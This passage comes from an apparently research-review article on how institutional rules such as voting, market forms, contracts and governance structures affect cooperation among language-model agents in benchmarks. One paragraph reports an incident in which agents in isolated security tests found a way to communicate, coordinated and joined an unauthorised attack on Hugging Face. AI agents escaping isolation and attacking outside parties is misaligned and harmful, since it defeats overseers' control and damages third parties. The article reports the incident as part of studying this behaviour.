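The agents' stated reasons and payments give better evidence that they responded to the rule. GPT-5.1 groups that failed under the vote had paid only 5 per cent of the target in the first round, and agents wrote of keeping their wealth to bargain with. GPT-4.1 mini agents often tried to avoid being the richest instead of filling the fund. After the richest agent dropped out, the survivors could cover the shortfall in only 33 per cent of games, compared with 96 per cent after the poorest dropped out.

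Chen also reports an "Institutional Alignment Gap", the difference between the models' losses and those of simulated cooperators that pay a random amount 10 per cent of the time. The gap is positive for all seven models when the poorest agent bears the loss, and negative for all seven when a random agent does. The raw losses are easier to interpret, because the simulated cooperators lose 4 per cent of agents under the first rule and 79 per cent under the second. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, lost almost the same share under both rules (19 and 18 per cent), yet its gaps of +15 and −60 points make the first rule look far more dangerous.

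### Deleting the sentence that names the loser

Chen then tested whether it matters that the prompt names who will bear the loss. In a one-round version of the game, Chen deleted the sentence saying that the poorest agent would be eliminated, but kept that rule in the software. The share of games in which the poorest agent was eliminated fell from 81 to 22 per cent, and payments rose from 29 to 129 per cent of the target.

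Chen attributes the difference to the naming, not the payoffs, which stayed the same. But deleting the sentence also removed the agents' information about those payoffs. An agent that doesn't know who will drop out can't tell that it is safe, so a purely calculating player would pay more too. Like the hidden cap, this experiment tests disclosure, and it can't separate the influence of a named target from the agents' use of information about that target.

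In the three-round version, deleting the sentence helped much less, because the agents could work out the hidden rule once one of them had dropped out. The poorest agent was still a victim in 65 per cent of games, down from 87 per cent. When the rule eliminated the richest agent, hiding it raised losses by 29 points, since the richest agent no longer knew that it should pay to save itself.

These tests used only GPT-5.1, which Chen chose because it had the highest losses when the poorest bore them. They covered 17 situations with four games each, or 68 games per rule and condition. Other models might respond less to the rule changes.

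### Five ways to run the same market

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, varies the rules of exchange in a small market. Four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers can supply it at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each can trade once per period. The best outcome is three trades, which create a surplus of (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120. The five market forms work as follows:

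- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed bid or ask, and the software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers post prices, and each buyer picks one seller or passes.
- In a posted-bid market, buyers post prices, and each seller picks one buyer or passes.
- In a continuous double auction, traders arrive one at a time and can accept a standing offer or post their own.
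- In bilateral bargaining, the software pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each side names one price.

The table gives the surplus as a percentage of the maximum:

| Market form | All models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Posted offer | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted bid | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
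| Double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Bargaining | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

Even ideal traders would do worse in bargaining than in the call market, because each buyer is equally likely to meet each seller. If every pair that could gain from trading did so, the average surplus would be 101.25, or 84 per cent of the maximum. Gemini had a perfect score in the call market, and its 81 per cent in bargaining is close to the best possible average under that rule. Claude's 33 per cent reflects many failures to agree.

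In the call market, the software matches orders and sets the price, which may be why three of the four models did so well in it. Similarly, *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that formal rules for pairing participants work more as their designers intended with language models than with people.

In the posted markets, the side that set the prices did worse. Buyers got 84 per cent of the surplus when sellers posted prices and 14 per cent when buyers posted them. The posting side often made its offers more generous than necessary. Posted markets produced about 1.5 trades per period, compared with 2.55 in the call market. Several buyers can pick the same seller, and then all but one miss out.

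The experiment has 10 markets of five periods each for every combination of model and form, all using the same values and costs. That is enough to show large differences in this market but not to rank the forms in general. The software treated unreadable answers as decisions not to trade, so poor formatting could lower a model's score.

In a market like this, honest traders would create the most surplus, but a buyer who understates what the good is worth may get a lower price or lose the trade. Efficiency therefore depends partly on how traders handle this conflict of interest, though the market isn't a standard social dilemma. Chupilkin holds the traders' payoffs fixed, but each form changes several rules together, including who names a price, who sees it and who can trade with whom. The study therefore compares whole institutions and can't show which of these differences matters most.

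### Reviews and payment in a code market

*House Rules* describes Game of Agents, an open-source testbed where language-model agents play poker tournaments, buy and sell code, and talk in a public chat. Two of its comparisons come closer to changing only one rule. In the first, agents given the same cooperative prompt bought 12.2 items in three hours when buyers could post public reviews and 2.5 when they couldn't. In the second, purchases rose from 12.2 to 32.0 when a purchase cost the buyer nothing instead of moving money from buyer to seller.

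The second result is unsurprising, since people would also take more of something free. Neither number measures whether the agents were better off, because a purchase may be useless. Without reviews, for example, buying less could be a sensible response to code of unknown quality. The 39 runs in the main collection cover changes in scoring, reviews, payment, visible identities and the mix of agents, so any single comparison probably rests on only a few runs.

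The poker tournaments give a clearer sign of strategic behaviour. When the score depended on finishing place, some agents practised extreme "laddering", which means avoiding risk to outlast the other players. Extreme laddering occurred in 19 of 291 cases, whereas shuffling the results within each game would produce about 0.76 cases. Poker is competitive, though, and the code market measures trade, so neither directly tests a social dilemma.

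### Seven historical governments at office work

*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* tests larger sets of rules. It turns seven historical governments into procedures for groups of 5 to 10 agents and uses a single agent as a baseline. It measures task success and resource use, such as time and the amount of text, but not cooperation. The agents share a goal and have no private payoffs, so the study examines organisation rather than social dilemmas.

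The first benchmark has 23 tasks, such as drafting emails and managing calendars. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Form | Main feature | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No division of labour | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | Chain of specialists | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet Union | Chain of specialists | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
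| Mongol Empire | Chain of specialists | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | One review stage | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| United States | Five review stages | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan | Independent units in parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | Seven voters | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

The paper reports a gap of more than 57 points between the best and worst institution within a single model. For MiniMax, the 57.1-point gap is between Tang China and the single agent, which isn't one of the seven governments. MiniMax's gap among the seven is 45.2 points. For Kimi and Gemini, the best and worst are both governments, with gaps of 58.6 and 60.5 points.

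No form was best with every model. Tang China came first with MiniMax and last with Gemini. In this form, a planner drafts a proposal, a reviewer approves it or sends it back, and six ministries carry it out in parallel. The review stage fixed errors for one model, but with Kimi the reviewer rejected proposals up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks hit the 32-step limit without approval.

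On a second benchmark, with 104 longer tasks, the gaps shrank to between 8 and 12 points, and the chains of specialists did best with all three models. Each score comes from one run and is reported without a margin of error, so chance could explain much of an 8-point gap between the highest and lowest of eight scores, though it can hardly explain a gap of 60 points.

The governance form, which the researchers describe as the only variable they changed, includes the number of agents, their order, their personas and sometimes an extra observer. With MiniMax, the Tang China form also used about ten times as much text per task as the single agent. The results can help someone choose among complete designs for a given model, but they don't isolate the effect of review, voting or any other single rule.

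### Separating a rule from its wording

Changing a rule for language models also means changing the prompt, and Chen checked the effect of wording most carefully. Removing dramatic words while keeping the same information lowered the rate at which the poorest agent was eliminated only slightly, from 87 to 84 per cent. The standard prompt told agents to survive and become the richest, and giving them a cooperative goal had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 68 per cent. The size of a rule's effect therefore depends on the agents' goal, though the poorest agent was still usually eliminated.

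X tested alternative wordings only for delegation, so the extra instruction in Resource Commons might work less well if worded differently. Chupilkin's prompts name each market form and give its rules, so a model may recall textbook descriptions of a "continuous double auction". CoopEval tried to prevent this kind of recall by disguising its games.

*Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between firms, changes only the governance section of its prompt. That section is empty in one condition, contains a written constitution in another, and carries notices from an enforcing institution in the third. The rest of the prompt stays the same, but the prompts still differ in length and tone. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) varies whose past actions each agent can see, and allows no messages between agents.

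Of these studies, only X's reports an analysis plan fixed in advance. X's final run reused some model responses collected before the protocol was complete, after a check that ignored their outcomes, so X describes the study as "pre-specified and frozen" before the final analysis. Chen, Chupilkin and the historical governments study report no such plan. Its absence matters more for comparisons chosen afterwards than for Chen's largest differences, which appear across hundreds of situations. A plan was most important for Resource Commons, because its main result under the selfish goal is based on seven requests.

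## What each kind of benchmark can and cannot show

A benchmark's results depend on whether it compares agents or rules, who the co-players are, whether the agents can adapt, and what counts as a good score.

| Benchmark | Stays the same | Varies | Co-players | How agents adapt | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of 2017–18 | Most rules among players | Physical settings, rewards for learning | Agents from the same training run | Continued learning | Group reward, equality, sustainability, peace |
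| Melting Pot and its contest | Game and strangers | Algorithms or entries | Own population and strangers | Only within an episode | Average reward of the agents under test |
| SocialJax | Game | Algorithms, reward sharing | Own population | Continued learning | Group reward |
| OpenSocialJax | Game and hidden recipes | Language models | Copies of the same model, one mixed team | Notes from earlier trials | Average reward |
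| AI Economist | Learning method, skills | Tax rules | Other learning workers | Training under each tax | Equality times productivity |
| GovSim | Resource and harvest rules | Language models | Copies of the same model | Discussion between months | Months before collapse |
| CoopEval | Payoff tables | Mechanisms and models | Six models in every combination | Reading the rules, reacting to past rounds | Average payoff |
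| One-rule experiments of 2026 | Goals and resources | One rule or set of rules, often also the model | Usually copies of the same model | Reading the rules, reacting to past rounds | Losses, surplus or requests |

Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar partners but doesn't vary the rules, and most experiments that do vary the rules use copies of one model. CoopEval mixes models, but it doesn't hold back any models or mechanisms for a final test. So no benchmark in the table shows how agents would do with unfamiliar partners under an unfamiliar rule.

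A test can also have fewer active agents than roles. In 576 episodes of the delegation study by X, different models fill the three roles. But the episode ends when the planning agent hands the task to a capable specialist, so only the planning agent acts. X therefore treats these episodes as a test of the planner, not of how different models interact.

Melting Pot scores the agents under test, while the benchmarks that vary the rules mostly score the group. An attack on a stranger can raise the first score and lower the second, as it did in the 2023 contest. Agapiou and colleagues explain that they couldn't use the group's total reward throughout Melting Pot because it is always zero in purely competitive games. For practical applications, they suggest also measuring the strangers' average reward, as a sign of how the agents might affect people. They also suggest measuring how equally the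 strangers share any gain or harm. The same test episodes provide all of these numbers, so reporting them would take almost no extra work.

### Institutions inside the fixed games

Even a benchmark that never varies its institution has one built in. Melting Pot treats the substrate as the physical part of the world, but some of its physical features act as institutional rules. The beam in Commons Harvest lets every player punish and exclude others. A room that one player can defend is close to being that player's property. Players see only a small area around them, so they can't check how much everyone else has taken, which is in effect a rule about disclosure.

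The 2021 Melting Pot results happen to compare two institutions. In self-play, prosocial groups earned much more than selfish ones in the open orchard but much less in rooms that one player can defend. Whether prosocial or selfish agents do better therefore depends partly on whether a player can own a piece of the orchard. The two maps also differ in layout, so ownership may not explain the whole difference. In SocialJax, selfish groups earned about as little in rooms with one entrance as on the open map, perhaps because they never learned to guard the entrance.

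Perolat and colleagues isolated the beam's effect in 2017 by disabling it and leaving the rest of the game unchanged. Researchers could also change one rule at a time in many existing games, for example by removing the beam, widening the agents' view or opening a second door. That would show which rankings of agents depend on rules the benchmarks weren't meant to test.

### How much of the score comes from the rule?

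CoopEval tests every model under every mechanism, so its results allow a rough comparison of how much each matters. These are the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report, without the two reputation mechanisms, where partners change every round:

| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
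| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

One can write each score as a sum of four parts:

score = overall average + effect of the rule + effect of the model + remainder.

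A rule's effect is its average score minus the overall average, and a model's effect is calculated the same way. Adding both effects to the overall average gives the model's expected score under that rule. The remainder, which is the actual score minus the expected one, reflects how well the model suits the rule (the interaction), along with chance. For example, contracts have an effect of 0.80 − 0.54 = 0.26 and Claude's effect is almost 0, so Claude's expected score under contracts is 0.80. Its actual score is 0.56, so the remainder is −0.24.

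Squaring each part and adding up the squares over all 24 scores gives 1.88 for the rules, 0.47 for the models and 0.27 for the remainder. The rules therefore account for 1.88/2.62 = 72 per cent of the variation. The CoopEval paper doesn't contain this split, which is original arithmetic from its published averages. The result changes greatly with the scores one includes:

| Scores included | Rule | Model | Remainder |
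|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| Without the "no mechanism" column | 17% | 56% | 27% |
| Without GPT-4o | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| Without either | 40% | 30% | 31% |

The top line suggests that having a mechanism at all makes a large difference, larger than the choice of model. The next line suggests that once one of the three mechanisms is in place, replacing a weak model would usually help more than switching to another mechanism. Most of the variation between models comes from GPT-4o, so the second result depends on which models are available.

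The 24 scores are also not independent, so an ordinary significance test, which assumes independence, would be misleading. Each model's average includes games against all the others, so GPT-4o's poor play affects the other models' scores, and deleting its row doesn't remove those games. Under contracts, the models' payments to one another also link their scores.

In two of the one-rule experiments, Chupilkin's market study and Chen's elimination game, each group consists of a single model, so one model's behaviour can't affect another's score. For the market study, the same arithmetic gives 32 per cent for the rule, 22 for the model and 46 for the remainder. For the elimination game, the shares are 27, 38 and 34 per cent. The remainder is large in both, so a rule's average effect is a poor guide to its effect on any one model. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score of the four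 models in the call market and in bargaining but the lowest in the double auction. Chupilkin concludes that studies should evaluate combinations of model and institution.

### Better agents or better rules?

Researchers disagree about where to put their effort. Agapiou and colleagues want agents that can solve social dilemmas for themselves. In their view, people stand out among mammals for social abilities, such as making promises, dividing work and creating norms and institutions, rather than for perception or memory. They hope training in Melting Pot will let groups of agents form an "artificial civil society" with its own institutions. If a norm of fairness would resolve a dilemma, agents that can understand and enforce fairness will earn more reward, so training will favour them. Such agents could cooperate even where nobody has the authority to impose rules or where nobody foresaw the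 problem.

Tewolde and colleagues doubt that prosocial agents would survive competition. Prompting or training a model to be prosocial works only if users and developers choose to do so, and in a one-off dilemma a model that free-rides earns more. They therefore look for mechanisms that give even a selfish agent a reason to cooperate. Their results fit this view, because GPT-4o, the only model that regularly cooperated without a mechanism, disappeared when more successful models spread. But they didn't test any model trained specifically to be prosocial, leaving fine-tuned agents to future work. Competitive pressure also depends on who chooses the agents, since a company that runs all the robots in its own warehouse can keep a prosocial model that would lose out in an open market.

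In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue for working on institutions as well as individual models, because agents that are each well aligned can still cause harm together when they share finite resources. (Guzman Piedrahita and Jin also worked on CoopEval.) In a mild example from Resource Commons, GPT-4.1 Mini agents that tried to maximise everyone's welfare shared out computing power less efficiently than purely self-interested agents.

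Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, wants institutional design to become a research field of its own, with people keeping authority over the goals. The article opens with an incident from July 2026. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate. They divided up tasks and developed shared conventions, and about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident counts against the hope that agents will build good institutions by themselves, since these agents cooperated well and did harm. But it is a single uncontrolled case and can't show which rules would have prevented the attack.

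The two approaches can also partly replace each other. Take CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, with a contract that makes a defector pay t points to the other player. Suppose each player values the other's points at w times its own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2w and defecting is worth (3 − t) + wt. Cooperating is therefore better if

t > (1 − 2w)/(1 − w),

for any w below 1, and the condition is the same if the other player defects. A selfish player (w = 0) needs a charge above 1. A player with w = 0.25 needs only two thirds of a point, and a player with w above 0.5 needs no contract. If the charge is 2 but the software can't always collect it, selfish players cooperate only if it succeeds more than half the time, while players with w = 0.25 need it to succeed more than a third of the time. Slightly prosocial agents can thus make a weakly enforced rule work, and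 neither the agents nor the rule would have been enough alone.

### A crossed design with unfamiliar agents and rules

A crossed design combines every agent with every rule, as CoopEval and Chen's grid already do. To test whether the results generalise, it would also need to hold some agents and rules back:

1. The organisers divide the co-players and the rules into practice sets and held-out sets. Developers can use the practice sets however they like.
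2. Each agent under test joins groups of practice partners and groups of held-out partners, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority.
3. Every group plays under practice rules and under held-out rules without further training. Agents that learn by reinforcement then train under the new rules and play again, which separates their immediate response from their later one.
4. The organisers report the rewards of the agents under test, their partners and the worst-off player separately.

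Here are some invented scores for one agent:

| | Practice rules | Held-out rules |
|---|---|---|
| Practice partners | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Held-out partners | 0.70 | 0.30 |

New partners alone lower this agent's score by 0.10, and new rules alone lower it by 0.15. If the two losses added up, the score with both would be 0.55. The actual score is 0.30, so the agent has a weakness that neither kind of test would find by itself.

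Some evidence suggests that practice with varied tasks helps agents work with new partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a single partner in a very wide variety of computer-generated environments. These agents learned general habits of working together and did better with people than agents trained by competing methods. All the players had the same goal, so the study doesn't show whether varied practice would help when someone can gain by defecting.

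The organisers would have to decide how new a held-out rule should be. A fine of 0.6 is hardly new to an agent that has practised with a fine of 0.3, but a mediator would be. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney, 2026) proposes a way to describe institutions separately from the agents in them. The description includes which positions exist, who has which rights and duties, who learns what, and the order of events, among other things. Sealed-bid and open auctions, for example, can share a rule for choosing the winner but differ in what the bidders know. A benchmark could begin with held-out rules that differ from the practice rules in one such respect, then add rules that differ in several. Gurney presents the scheme as provisional, and nobody seems to have built a benchmark from it yet.

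Each rule also needs to be tested in several wordings. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that an experiment that uses only one wording measures the effect of that wording, because language models can respond differently to two sentences with the same meaning. The study averages over many wordings. In one analysis, it draws them from a pool of 26.

Finally, the design needs broken versions of the rules, which keep the procedure but remove the part that is supposed to make it work. Han uses such controls in a task where 16 cards each hold a clue to which of 12 answers is right. Four copies of a small language model read four cards each, and software checks and combines their notes for a final decision. This arrangement was always right and beat a model with almost nine times as many parameters, given the same number of calls, by 58 percentage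 points. With only three readers and two cards each, accuracy fell to 26 per cent, so the benefit came from combining the clues rather than from the procedure itself.

Han's agents share a goal, but the same idea would work in a social dilemma. The software could let players sign a contract but never collect the payments, or it could shuffle their reputations at random. If cooperation rose as much in the first few rounds as it does with enforced contracts or accurate reputations, the wording or the ceremony of signing would be responsible, not the incentives.

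### What it would cost

The crossed design is affordable with language models. CoopEval required 8,586 decisions per model, or about 51,500 in total. A new benchmark with 12 models, 12 rules and 4 games would have 576 combinations. Playing each combination with 5 wordings and 4 groups of partners would take 11,520 matches. With 3 players and 15 rounds per match, the models would make about 518,000 decisions, ten times as many as in CoopEval. If each decision used 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) at an assumed price of $5 per million, the benchmark would cost about $5,200 to run. Models that reason at length could cost many times more.

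This estimate relies on a sample of the possible groups. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that testing whole populations quickly becomes complex and costly. If a group can include several copies of a model, twelve models can form 78 pairs, 364 groups of three and 31,824 groups of seven, the number of players in Clean Up.

Reinforcement learning takes more computation because each algorithm has to train under each rule. Testing six algorithms under 12 rules in four games, with three repetitions of each combination, requires 864 training runs. If each run took 3 hours, about the time SocialJax needs for a billion steps of its fastest games, one graphics processor would finish in 108 days. At the 150 hours per run that Guo and colleagues estimated for Melting Pot, it would take almost 15 years.

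The larger burden may be people's time, because somebody has to check the incentives under every rule and build unfamiliar agents that can act under all of them. For example, a Melting Pot bot trained without contracts can't sign one. The organisers also have to keep the held-out rules secret and replace them once they are published, since developers will tune their agents to anything public, as they did in the 2023 contest.

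Törnberg recommends factorial experiments, which combine several rules, because one rule may strengthen or undermine another. Six optional rules make 64 combinations, but a well-chosen half is enough to estimate the effect of each rule and of each pair if interactions among four or more rules are negligible.

Playing more matches can't make up for testing too few rules. Chen's 33,924 games give precise measurements for five rules, but those are a small sample of the rules that agents might face. Suppose an agent's true score varies from rule to rule with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its average over four randomly chosen rules then estimates its average over all such rules with a standard error of 0.1, however many matches it plays under each. Halving that error would take 16 rules.
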